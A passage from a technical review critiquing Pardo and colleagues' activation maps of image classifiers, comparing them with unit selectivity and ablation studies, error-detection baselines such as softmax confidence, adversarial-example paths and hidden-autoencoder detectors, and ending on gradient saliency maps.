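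The plots also contained a smaller group of inhibited units close to the streaks, and a much larger group whose activations stayed near zero. A few scattered units responded weakly to every digit. Sorting the units makes individual errors, such as the 6 mistaken for a 4, easier to read.

Equal shares and bright streaks would both appear even if no unit responded selectively to any digit. If the expected activations were pure noise, each of the 200 units in a layer would be assigned to a random digit, so each digit would get about 20 units, give or take four. The units assigned to 4 would be those whose value for 4 was the largest of their ten values. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so these units would form a bright column in the plot for 4, while the other units' values for 4 would average 0.17 standard deviations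 below the mean.

The real streaks may be much stronger than that. To check, one could sort the units using half of the pictures and plot their responses to the other half, which would remove streaks caused by noise. Sorting an untrained network's units the same way would show how much of the pattern comes from training, since random layers also respond differently to different digits. The published plots can't show whether preferences grow stronger with depth, because Pardo and colleagues scaled each layer separately to a maximum of 1.

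### Decoding the mean code

Decoding a class's mean code generally does not give the class's mean activation pattern. Suppose each code is a single number z, the decoder computes the activation h = z², and a class has two pictures with codes +1 and −1. Both pictures have an activation of 1, so the mean activation is 1, but the mean code is 0, which decodes to 0.

For a smooth decoder with a one-number code, the mean activation is approximately

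g(z̄) + ½ · g″(z̄) · Var(z)

where z̄ is the mean code and g″ measures how sharply the decoder curves. In the example, g″ is 2 and the variance is 1, so the second term supplies the whole answer. Decoding the mean code works well only if the decoder is nearly linear across the region that the class occupies. The decoder that Pardo and colleagues used has three layers of ELU units and can curve a good deal.

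A class can also form separate groups on the map, as the light and dark digits of SVHN did in the study by Rauber and colleagues. The class's mean code may then fall between the groups, or among pictures of another class, and decode to a pattern that no picture of the class produces.

None of this is necessary, because the mean activation is easy to calculate directly. Pardo and colleagues begin with an integral over every possible combination of activations and call it intractable. They are right about the integral, since a grid with only ten values per unit would have 10^2400 points. But estimating a mean doesn't require the full distribution. It is enough to add up the recorded activations of a class and divide by the number of pictures:

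E[h | H_k] ≈ (1/N_k) Σ h

MNIST has about 6,000 training pictures of each digit, so the standard error of each unit's mean activation for a digit is about 1.3% of that unit's standard deviation within the class, however many units the network has. Computing the means for all ten digits takes 60,000 × 2,400 = 144 million additions, which is trivial for a modern computer.

In *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021) compared networks' activations between classes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They joined the activations of all layers, including convolutional ones, into one vector and averaged it over the pictures of each class. They then measured the cosine distance between the mean vectors of every pair of classes, which is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for perpendicular ones. The average over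 all pairs, which they call introspectability, measures how distinct the classes' activations are.

Carmichael and colleagues used the score in an automated search for network designs. When the search optimized only for accuracy, the median network had a score of 0.255 on MNIST but 0.077 on CIFAR-10. Clearly separate paths for each digit may therefore appear largely because MNIST is easy.

### Units without a real preference

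Assigning each unit to the class with its largest expected activation gives a class even to units that respond about equally to all classes. The table shows expected activations for three invented units in a classifier that distinguishes four digits.

| Unit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Assigned digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Q | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1 |
| R | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 0.00 | 2 |

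The label is reasonable for P. Q responds almost equally to all four digits, so a slightly different sample of pictures could give it another label. R stands out because it switches off for 3s, which makes it informative about 3s, but sorting would place it among the units for 2.

The colouring hides less than the sorting, since Q would look grey. But R would be a mixture of the colours for 0, 1 and 2, which is hard to recognise as "not 3". Publishing the expected activations, or at least the gap between the largest and the others, would avoid both problems.

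### Neuron maps

Rauber and colleagues arranged units without assigning them to classes first. On their neuron maps, each point is a unit instead of a picture. The distance between units i and j is

d_ij = 1 − |r_ij|

where r_ij is the correlation between their activations over a set of pictures. Two units that always rise and fall together have a distance of 0, and so do two units that always move in opposite directions. Rauber and colleagues placed the points with multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all the distances. They preferred it to t-SNE for this purpose because it kept units that discriminate the same class closer together.

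They made such maps for the last hidden layer of their convolutional MNIST network, which has 512 units, and coloured each unit by how well it separated 8s from the other digits. The units that did this best were scattered over the map before training and close together afterwards. The same was true for the other nine digits.

Some of this clustering is unavoidable. If two units each have a correlation of 0.9 with the label "8", their correlation with each other must be at least 0.9² − (1 − 0.9²) = 0.62. With correlations of 0.5, the two units could be uncorrelated. The change during training therefore shows mainly that some units became strongly correlated with a class. Correlated activations alone cannot establish Rauber and colleagues' conclusion that the units work together in the classification.

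For SVHN, Rauber and colleagues also coloured each hidden unit by the class it discriminates best, the one with the largest score. Units of the same colour formed compact groups. The researchers warn that even a brightly coloured unit may discriminate poorly in absolute terms, because they normalised the scores within each class.

A class label can leave out much of what a unit responds to. Unit 460 in this network was labeled 3, but it responded mostly to 3s on a light background, which form one of the two groups of 3s on the activation map. It also responded strongly to a picture of a 5 that looks rather like a 3. An average over all 3s would combine the pictures that activate this unit with those that don't.

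### Removing units

A unit can respond to a class without affecting the classifier's answer, for example if the next layer gives it weights close to zero. To find out what a unit contributes, researchers ablate it (remove it, usually by fixing its output at zero) and measure how the classifier's performance changes. In a convolutional layer, they normally ablate a whole channel.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether units with a strong class preference matter more than others. They measured the preference with a class selectivity index:

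selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its mean over all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The invented units P, Q and R score 0.88, 0.01 and 0.24. The index suits ReLU units, whose activations are never negative. ELU activations can be negative, which can push the index outside the range 0 to 1. Means of 0.5 and −0.4 give a selectivity of 9.

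In a perceptron trained on MNIST, selectivity barely correlated with the damage caused by removing a unit (rank correlation 0.095). Many highly selective units could be removed with little effect. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance and that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

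In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a unit with a narrow role. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional classifier, to recognise 365 kinds of place, then removed units from it. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

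Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity does not predict how much removing it reduces overall accuracy, but found that removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-affected class. Chance may contribute to that damage, since the largest of 365 changes in class accuracy will usually look substantial. However, removing random directions in activation space, each a mixture of many units, did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing single units.

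They also tried to predict which class would be harmed most. A simple classifier given a unit's selectivity for every class was right for 38% of units in networks it had not been trained on, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Selectivity therefore helps a good deal in predicting a unit's role, but the classifier was still wrong for most units. Matching units to classes might be easier with ten digits than with hundreds of places, many of which contain the same objects.

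Removing one unit at a time can also miss units that duplicate each other. Suppose two units each add 3 to the evidence for a digit and the output requires only 2.2. Removing either one still leaves enough evidence, but removing both leaves none. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a 2020 review of this debate, describes a 2018 study that confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed several units in succession. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing the ten most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class by more than 40% on average, while removing random units had almost no effect.

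Dropout encourages this kind of duplication. When Zhou and colleagues added it to a convolutional layer, class information spread over many units, and each unit mattered less to any single class. Pardo and colleagues used dropout in all their layers, so removing one unit from their classifier would probably reveal little.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether a network needs selective units. They added the average selectivity index to the training objective, weighted to either encourage or discourage selectivity. Discouraging it in ResNet18, trained on 200 classes of small photographs, lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity about twentyfold while losing around two percentage points of accuracy. Encouraging selectivity lowered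 accuracy in every network they tried.

A network could meet this objective by merely moving its class preferences from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this and found that the most selective combinations also became less selective. Their results show that a classifier doesn't need strongly selective units, but an ordinary classifier may still rely on the ones it has. The stage of training may matter too, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning during the first epochs.

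Later experiments on other kinds of network had equally mixed results. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) removed small groups of class-specific units from a sound-recognition model with 36,864 units. Removing 22 units that responded to both angry and happy speech made the model worse at recognising those two emotions. But when they removed 26 units that responded to classical music and jazz, the main change they reported was better recognition of country and pop.

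In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), the units lie on a sheet where neighbours have similar roles, so their order is meaningful. Suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired the model's face recognition.

The clearest recent case against relying on selectivity comes from radar images. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a model that reconstructs hidden parts of a scene, and does so less well when the image contains speckle, a grainy noise typical of radar. They found 36 units that responded selectively to speckle and reset them to the values they would have had without the noise. This made the reconstruction slightly worse, recovering −2.5% of the lost quality, while resetting 64 other units recovered 44.1%.

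Singh and Krishna chose those 64 units by multiplying the change that speckle caused in each activation by the gradient of the reconstruction score. The product estimates how much the change affected the score. These units respond to noise and scene content instead of classes, so the figures don't apply to digits. The choice of method is still relevant because a gradient, unlike an average activation, takes account of what the later layers do with a unit.

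Researchers have looked for other signs that a unit is important. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that removing 2,672 units with close counterparts in another language model did far more damage than removing the same number of other units from the same layers. Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a unit's weights predicted how much damage removing it did, both overall and to single classes.

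Weight size is a weaker guide to the importance of individual connections. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the largest 10% of individual weights with the 10% whose removal changed accuracy most. The two sets overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

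Pardo and colleagues did not run an ablation test on the reordered units, but one would be simple to run. A researcher could remove all the units assigned to the digit 4 in one layer, compare the loss of accuracy on 4s with the loss on other digits, and then repeat this with the same number of random units. Setting an ELU unit to zero may not switch it off, because an inactive unit can rest near −1, so the result should be checked with more than one replacement value.

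### On/off codes

Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, describe hidden units by whether they are on or off. Their MNIST classifier has hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLU units, so each picture produces a string of 80 ones and zeros. They call this string the picture's neural code, which is unrelated to an autoencoder's code. They look for equations that all the strings from a digit's training pictures satisfy.

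A small example is a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first hidden unit is 1 if at least one input is 1, and the second is 1 only if both are. Written in the order input, input, first hidden unit, second hidden unit, the strings for output 1 are 1010 and 0110. These are the only strings that satisfy x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the equations completely describe what the network does.

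Yerrapati and colleagues state a theorem that extends this to trained classifiers, under which a network assigns an input to a class exactly when the input's string satisfies that class's equations. This works in the small example because its units output only 0 or 1, but a ReLU unit also passes on how active it is. If a network has two hidden units and chooses the class whose unit is more active, activations of (3, 1) and (1, 3) lead to different answers, even though both give the string 11. Also, eighty units allow about 10^24 strings, so a new picture can easily produce one that no training picture did.

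The more useful part for understanding units works in the opposite direction from the sorting by Pardo and colleagues. For each hidden unit, Yerrapati and colleagues compute the difference between the average of all the training pictures that switch it on and the average of those that leave it off. The resulting image shows where ink makes the unit more or less likely to be on. It can reveal a stroke that several digits share, which a single class label would hide.

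They also examined the weights between the 16 units of the last hidden layer and the ten outputs. No digit depended on a single unit. Unit 3 supports the answers 3 and 6 and counts against 9, while unit 5 counts against 0, 1 and 6. Because units have more than one role, sorting them into ten groups always discards part of what they do. This is a small example of how networks spread features over many units.

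Weights alone can mislead, since a large weight has no effect while its unit is off. In the last hidden layer, the exact contribution is easy to calculate. Unit i changes the gap between the evidence for classes k and j by

(w_ki − w_ji) · h_i

where w_ki and w_ji are its weights to the two outputs. If a unit has equal weights to "4" and "9", it does nothing to tell those digits apart, even if 4s activate it more than any other digit does.

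## Detecting errors, noise and adversarial inputs from map position

Most of the digits that the MNIST classifier got wrong lie between the class regions of its activation map, so a new picture that lands there may also be misclassified. Pardo and colleagues quantify this risk with the error estimator, which predicts the base-10 logarithm of the classifier's error from the code, and they use the negative of the prediction as a confidence score. A system could use the score to set doubtful pictures aside, or to give a classifier with low confidence less weight when several classifiers vote.

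### Results of the error estimator

Pardo and colleagues ran the estimator on the test pictures of both datasets and compared its output for correctly and incorrectly classified ones. On MNIST, the estimated error was on average two to three orders of magnitude higher for the misclassified digits.

That is a large difference, but an average doesn't show how many errors a user would catch. The classifier made only 343 errors on 10,000 digits, so even a good score can produce many false alarms. For example, a threshold that flagged 90% of the errors and 5% of the correct answers would flag 309 errors and 483 correct answers, so about six in ten alarms would be false. Pardo and colleagues give no detection or false alarm rates.

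The estimator did less well on CIFAR-10, where the cat and dog regions overlap. A cat image that falls in the dog region has a code like that of an ordinary dog image, so the estimator predicts a low error. Pardo and colleagues report estimates between 0.01 and 0.001 for classes that the classifier often gets wrong, such as cats, birds and dogs.

The true error of a misclassified picture cannot be that small. If the output a for the correct class is no higher than the output b for some wrong class, then

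e ≥ ½[(1 − a)² + b²] ≥ 0.25

and the minimum occurs when both outputs are 0.5. An estimate of 0.01 for a misclassified picture is therefore too low by a factor of at least 25.

The logarithm probably makes this worse. A network trained by least squares to predict a logarithm learns the average logarithm at each position, which gives little weight to a few large errors. Suppose 90% of the pictures at some position have an error of 0.001 and the other 10% are misclassified, with an error of 0.5. Their average error is 0.051, but their average logarithm is −2.73, which corresponds to an error of 0.0019.

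The average logarithm of the error can even rank a less safe position as safer. If 5% of the pictures at one position are misclassified with an error of 0.5 and the rest have an error of 0.00001, the average logarithm is −4.8. A position where every picture has an error of 0.001 gets −3, so it looks less safe, even though the classifier makes no mistakes there. Training the estimator to predict the probability of a mistake would avoid this.

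Pardo and colleagues consider the CIFAR-10 result positive in many ways, because the estimates were higher for the classes on which the classifier did worse. This helps to compare classes, but a user deciding whether to trust one answer needs to distinguish pictures within a class.

A score based on the code also can't detect errors better than the best score based on the full activation vector, because any score computed from the code can be computed from the full vector by running the encoder first. It can do worse, because pictures with the same code get the same score even if their full vectors differ in a way that would reveal the errors.

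This argument compares the best possible rules, but training may not find them. An estimator with 2,400 inputs and few errors to learn from could overfit and do worse than one with two inputs. Pardo and colleagues did not train a 2,400-input estimator for comparison.

### The classifier's own confidence

Most classifiers end with the softmax function, which turns the output scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest of these probabilities is the usual baseline for detecting errors. It is the simplest alternative to the estimator and needs no extra network, but Pardo and colleagues did not compare the two.

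The paper's classifiers have sigmoid outputs, which need not add up to 1, but the highest output would still work as a score. One could also calculate the squared error as if the classifier's answer were correct. For the dark 1 in the small example network, this gives 0.0016, which is the true error because the network is right. The result is too low when the classifier is wrong, but so are many of the estimator's predictions. Without a comparison between the estimator and these output-based scores, it is unclear whether the map detects any errors that the outputs would miss.

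Studies of other classifiers suggest that the baseline is hard to beat. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence scores from several research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. Its main measure sorts the test pictures from most to least confident, calculates the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on, and averages these rates. If a classifier gets one of five pictures wrong and the score ranks that picture last, the rates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, which average 0.04. If the score ranks it fourth, the average rises to 0.09.

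One of the methods, ConfidNet, resembles the error estimator because it is a trained extension of the classifier that predicts the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. The table shows its results for ordinary test pictures. The measure is multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. The last column uses softmax probabilities averaged over 50 passes with random units switched off.

| Dataset | Top probability | ConfidNet | Top probability, 50 passes |
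|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 62.3 | 143 | 52.6 |
| Groups of ImageNet classes (BREEDS) | 8.19 | 8.30 | 7.79 |
| Tissue samples (CAMELYON) | 10.1 | 5.04 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.23 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.81 | 4.75 |

ConfidNet beat the plain top probability on three of the six datasets but was far worse on the wildlife photographs. The 50-pass version beat ConfidNet on every dataset except the tissue samples, partly because it makes the classifier more accurate, which this measure also rewards. No method that Jaeger and colleagues tested was better overall than the softmax baselines across all the datasets and types of changed input.

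Jaeger and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation vector is from the class means while allowing for the spread of the data. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the distance did worse than the top probability on ordinary test pictures, scoring 1.48 against 0.95 (lower is better). It did better, with 185 against 208, when the test also included pictures from Tiny ImageNet of classes that the classifier had never learned. Unusual activations may therefore be better evidence of an unfamiliar kind of picture than of a mistake on a familiar one.

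Rounding can also make the baseline look weaker than it is. At the usual 32-bit precision, many of a confident classifier's top probabilities round to exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank those pictures against each other. Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random scores give 50%. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer's AUROC was 94.90% at 64-bit and 85.85% at 32-bit precision.

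More recent experiments found the same for ordinary errors. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared two ways of detecting its errors. The top probability had an AUROC of 0.923. The distance from a picture's 512 last-layer activations to the average for its predicted class, with each unit scaled by its standard deviation, had an AUROC of 0.822.

A small model that used the top probability and the entropy (how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes) had an AUROC of 0.924. Adding the distance lowered it to 0.881. The model had learned from 1,000 pictures with only 76 errors, which may have been too few.

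Gogulapati also tested how many answers a system could accept while keeping the error rate below 5%. Each threshold had to pass a strict statistical test on a separate set of labelled pictures. With 1,000 of these pictures, the system accepted 84.82% of the test set using the entropy score, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong. Using the combination that included distance, it accepted 80.61%, and 2.21% of those were wrong. With 250 labelled pictures, neither distance alone nor this combination passed the test at any threshold. The study covers one training run and a very simple distance measure, so a better measure might improve the results.

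Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, investigated why activations add so little. They tested 19 existing scores on several ImageNet classifiers, and most of those based on activations did worse than the top probability. Scores that compared a picture with its predicted class beat scores that compared it with the whole training set by 5.6 percentage points of AUROC. But when Shin and Kim combined each kind with the top probability, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. They argue this is because the classifier's outputs already contain most of what the activations show about the separation between classes.

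Shin and Kim found useful information in what remained of the activation vectors after removing the 512 strongest directions of variation. They scored how unusual this remainder was for the predicted class. Combining that score with the top probability raised the average AUROC on altered and unusual pictures from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4, their weakest baseline, and from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The gains were small, but the combination did at least as well as the top probability alone in 382 of 385 tests on their main measure.

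This result is a problem for activation maps. An autoencoder with a two-number code keeps the strongest differences between vectors, which are mostly differences between classes in a well-trained classifier, and discards nearly everything else. The code may therefore repeat what the outputs already show, while the additional evidence stays in the reconstruction error. Shin and Kim found that it made little difference whether they used PCA or an autoencoder to separate out the remainder. However, a reconstruction from two numbers misses far more than a reconstruction from 512 directions, so the plain reconstruction error would contain a lot of class information as well as the useful evidence.

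Their method also shares a weakness with the map. If a picture's activations are typical of the wrong class in every respect, the remainder looks normal too. Some of the cats in the dog region may be like this, while others may have unusual activations that two numbers can't represent.

Results are less uniform outside the standard datasets. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites careful evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones, but also a medical image benchmark in which no score was best in every setting.

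### Total Activation Classifiers

Researchers can train a network to produce chosen class patterns in its activations, instead of looking for patterns that happen to form there. *Constraining Representations Yields Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Monteiro, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) calls the result a Total Activation Classifier (TAC). Each class is given a random string of zeros and ones, called a class code, which is unrelated to an autoencoder's code.

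The TAC divides the channels of each chosen layer into equal groups and adds up the activations in each group. The totals from all the layers form an activation profile with as many entries as a class code. Training pushes each profile towards the code of its picture's class. For a new picture, the TAC chooses the class with the nearest code, and a smaller distance means higher confidence. On CIFAR-10, Monteiro and colleagues used 16 groups in each of three layers, so the codes had 48 entries.

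In a shorter example with six entries, the code for cats is 110010 and the code for dogs is 011001. The distance is the sum of the differences between the profile and the code.

| Activation profile | Distance to "cat" | Distance to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The TAC classifies both pictures as cats, but the second answer is doubtful because its distance is larger, at 2.0. Doubtful answers are easier to detect with a long code than with a two-number map. Two random codes of 48 entries differ in 24 places on average, so a profile has to change in many places before it matches another class.

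Monteiro and colleagues can also attach a TAC to a finished classifier. Small trainable networks then produce the profile from the classifier's layers, and no gradients flow back, so the classifier stays the same. Pardo and colleagues took the same precaution with their autoencoder, but unlike the autoencoder, the TAC is trained using the class labels.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, in percent. HWU64 and CLINC150 contain written requests instead of pictures. The third column uses the highest output before the softmax function.

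| Dataset | Top probability | Highest raw output | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HWU64 | 89.39 | 89.36 | 89.25 |
| CLINC150 | 90.56 | 91.36 | 93.25 |
| ImageNet | 80.74 | 53.69 | 89.41 |

Monteiro and colleagues got their best ImageNet results using only the last layer, which makes their large gain less relevant to joined layers. Their baseline was also rather weak. Shin and Kim report an AUROC of about 0.878 for the top probability of a similar vision transformer on ImageNet, and against that baseline the gain would be less than two points. The two classifiers may have had different weights, and rounding could also have lowered the weaker baseline.

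Monteiro and colleagues argue that adding a TAC can only improve on an existing confidence score, since a system can reject a picture when either score is low. That is true with perfectly chosen thresholds, because one option is to ignore the TAC. But Gogulapati's result shows that a combination learned from limited data can be worse than the original score.

### Noisy copies of one digit

To see how noise moves a point on the map, Pardo and colleagues took one handwritten 1 from the MNIST test set and made 200 copies, each with different random noise. They passed the copies through the classifier and the encoder and drew an arrow from the original position to each new one. They repeated this with stronger noise, up to a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel. The plots resemble the constellation diagrams used in digital radio, which show how noise scatters received signals around their intended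 positions.

The classifier had trained only on clean digits. As the noise increased, the points moved further from their starting position, and the classifier began to mistake the 1 for a 2 or a 4 while the noise was still fairly weak. The map shows which classes the points move towards, which an accuracy figure would not. A table of the wrong answers would give much of the same information without an autoencoder.

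Pardo and colleagues then trained an identical network with noise ranging from σ = 0 to σ = 1. The copies of the same digit moved much less on this network's map, and fewer ended up in the wrong class. This fits earlier findings that training with noise makes networks more resistant to it.

The comparison uses a single digit, which may not be typical, and the two maps may differ in scale. If one encoder spreads its points half as widely as the other, the same disturbance will produce arrows half as long. Dividing the length of the arrows by the distance between class centres would make the comparison fairer. An encoder trained on clean pictures may also place noisy activations unpredictably, because its training included nothing like them.

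Random noise is a mild test for its size. At σ = 0.3, the changes to the 784 pixels have a combined length of about 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, compared with about 9.4 for a typical MNIST digit. But the noise spreads over 784 independent directions, so it typically moves the picture by only 0.3 along any single direction, such as the one that leads most quickly to a 4. An attacker can create an adversarial example with a much smaller change by choosing the direction.

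### Paths of adversarial examples

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds such a direction from the classifier's gradients. Pardo and colleagues used a version that takes many small steps towards a chosen wrong class. They applied it to six CIFAR-10 test pictures, with each of the ten classes as a target, for 100 steps at ε = 0.01. After each step they encoded the activations, so every attempt appears as a path on the map.

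Paths from a picture of a white car reached the ship, plane and truck classes, but did not reach the bird, deer, dog or horse classes within 100 steps. The classes reached are all vehicles, so the classifier's activations may reflect some similarity between vehicle classes. Six pictures are too few to establish which classes are easy to reach.

The size of the changes is also uncertain. ε normally limits how much a pixel can change, but Pardo and colleagues don't say whether their limit applies to each step or to the whole attack. If it applies to each step and pixel values run from 0 to 1, 100 steps could turn a black pixel white, and the result might no longer look like the original picture.

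Pardo and colleagues note that the paths cross regions where the estimator predicts large errors, and suggest that a well-trained estimator could detect attacks at these crossings. However, any gradual change from one class to another has to cross such a region, even a harmless blend of a car and a ship. At the boundary between classes, the two highest outputs are equal, so the true error is at least 0.25 by the earlier calculation.

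A defender would usually not see the crossing anyway, because the attacker can make the intermediate versions privately and submit only the last one. If the attack has succeeded, that picture is at the end of the path, where the estimated error may be low again.

Several paths also ran along the same parts of the map, and Pardo and colleagues suggest that some activation patterns act as a "gateway" to particular classes. If the classifier does have such gateways, a defender could concentrate on a few vulnerable patterns. But the overlap could also come from flattening the data into a map. A flat map usually has no room for a border between every pair of classes, so some paths have to pass through a third class or a gap. These paths can share a route on the map even if they are far apart in the space of the 1,536 recorded activations.

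A better test would compare the paths in the full activation space. If two paths cross on the map, their activation vectors there should also be unusually close together. Ordinary blends between pictures of the same classes would be a control, since their paths also have to go from one region to another. Training several autoencoders on the same classifier would show whether the gateways stay between the same classes or change with the layout of the map.

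### A secret autoencoder as a detector

Pardo and colleagues also propose keeping the autoencoder secret, like a private key. An attacker who knows only the classifier could still fool it, but could not calculate how to make the activations look normal to the autoencoder. The researchers expect the altered picture to produce activations far from the usual patterns, which the autoencoder would reveal.

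Pardo and colleagues' own experiment gives little support for this. They define a successful attack as a path from the region of the correct class to the region of the target class, so by definition the altered picture ends up among ordinary points. Its code would look normal even though the attacker had never seen the autoencoder. Its reconstruction error might still be unusually large, but they did not measure it.

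Other researchers have found clearer signs of attacks in activations that they did not compress to two numbers. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues first compared a picture's activations in one layer with those of its nearest training pictures. They later measured its distances to reference points for each class in every layer, which gave a trace of how its activations changed from layer to layer. Adversarial pictures tended to have different traces from authentic ones, and a detector trained on the traces performed well against common attacks. Because this method keeps the layers separate, it can detect activations that change in an unusual way but end up in an ordinary position. A single point computed from all the layers together may hide such changes.

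Carrara and colleagues tested only attackers who did not know about the detector, and left attackers who did know about it to later work. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) note in *GraphRectify* that attackers who take a detector into account have often bypassed detectors that looked reliable in easier tests. They therefore evaluated their own detector only against attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector.

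At least one detector still works under such a test. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) describes a detector based on how activations change from layer to layer. It initially detected almost 100% of successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and at worst 85% when two attacks also targeted the detector. This is encouraging, but these results don't show how well it would detect stronger attacks.

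There is also a theoretical reason for caution. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector reliable for changes up to size ε can be turned into a classifier reliable for changes up to ε/2. A detector is reliable here if it classifies the clean picture correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct class or rejects the picture.

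The new classifier runs the detector on a picture that someone may have altered by up to ε/2. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier uses the detector's answer. If not, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that answer. The search always succeeds because the original clean picture is within this distance. The answer is correct because every picture in the search is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong class within ε of the original.

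For a real network, the search would take far too long, so the proof is mainly useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. For example, a detector that is 90% reliable on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel implies a classifier that is 90% reliable up to 4/255. The best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at the time. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are more likely to be limited by a shortage of training data than by computing time, and the construction needs no more data than the detector. Its unlimited computing time could still explain the improvement in principle.

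The proof also works in the other direction, so detection is about as hard as robust classification rather than hopeless. The proof assumes nothing about how a detector works, so it also covers detectors based on activation maps. But it concerns the worst possible altered picture, which secrecy is meant to stop an attacker from finding.

The closest test of the secrecy idea is the Total Activation Classifier. *Monitor your models with Total Activation Classifiers*, by Monteiro, Rodríguez and colleagues, describes a hidden monitor that reads the activations of a public classifier. The monitor can make its own prediction and raise an alarm if the classifier's differs, or it can measure how well the activations match a class code.

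In the 2022 paper, Monteiro and colleagues tested the monitor on attacked pictures. When the attacks used only the public classifier, that classifier's accuracy fell to 0%, while the monitor still classified 53.74% of the pictures correctly under the most damaging attack. When the attackers also had full access to the monitor, its accuracy fell to 2.42%. The two tests used somewhat different versions of the monitor, with accuracies of 90.76% and 93.23% on clean pictures, but this cannot explain the drop.

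Secrecy therefore provided nearly all of the monitor's protection. It might protect an autoencoder in the same way, but the comparison with a private key overstates this protection. Cryptographers design systems to stay secure when everything except the key is public, and they can estimate how much work it takes to guess a key of a given length. Nobody has a similar estimate for a hidden autoencoder, and an attacker might be able to train a close substitute on the public classifier's activations.

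A leaked autoencoder is also harder to replace than a leaked key, because a new one needs training and may respond to attacks in much the same way. The autoencoder must change whenever the classifier does, because a new classifier produces different activations. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's method addresses this by keeping the main part of a detector and training only the part that translates the new network's activations. Across three image datasets and three changes of network, this worked better overall than training a new detector from scratch, although the advantage was unreliable with very little data.

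## What maps show that saliency methods miss, and the reverse

An activation map shows where a picture lies among thousands of others, but not which part of the picture determined that position. Saliency maps mark influential pixels, but each covers only one picture.

### How a saliency map is computed

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient of a class score. Let S be the score for a class before the final sigmoid or softmax function, and let x be the list of pixel values. The saliency of pixel i is

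∂S/∂x_i

which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel's value rose slightly. The computer works backwards through the layers, as it does in training, but continues to the pixels and leaves the weights alone.

In the small example network, the evidence for "1" is S = C − D. The saliency map shows the gradient at each of the nine pixels as a colour. For the dark 1, the gradient is 1.57 at the centre pixel, 1.11 at each of the other two pixels in the middle column, and −0.23 at each of the six outer pixels. More ink in the middle column would therefore increase S, and more ink on either side would decrease it.

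A gradient describes only small changes. If a unit has levelled off, a pixel can matter a good deal to the score and still have a gradient near zero. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline x̄, usually a blank picture, to the actual one:

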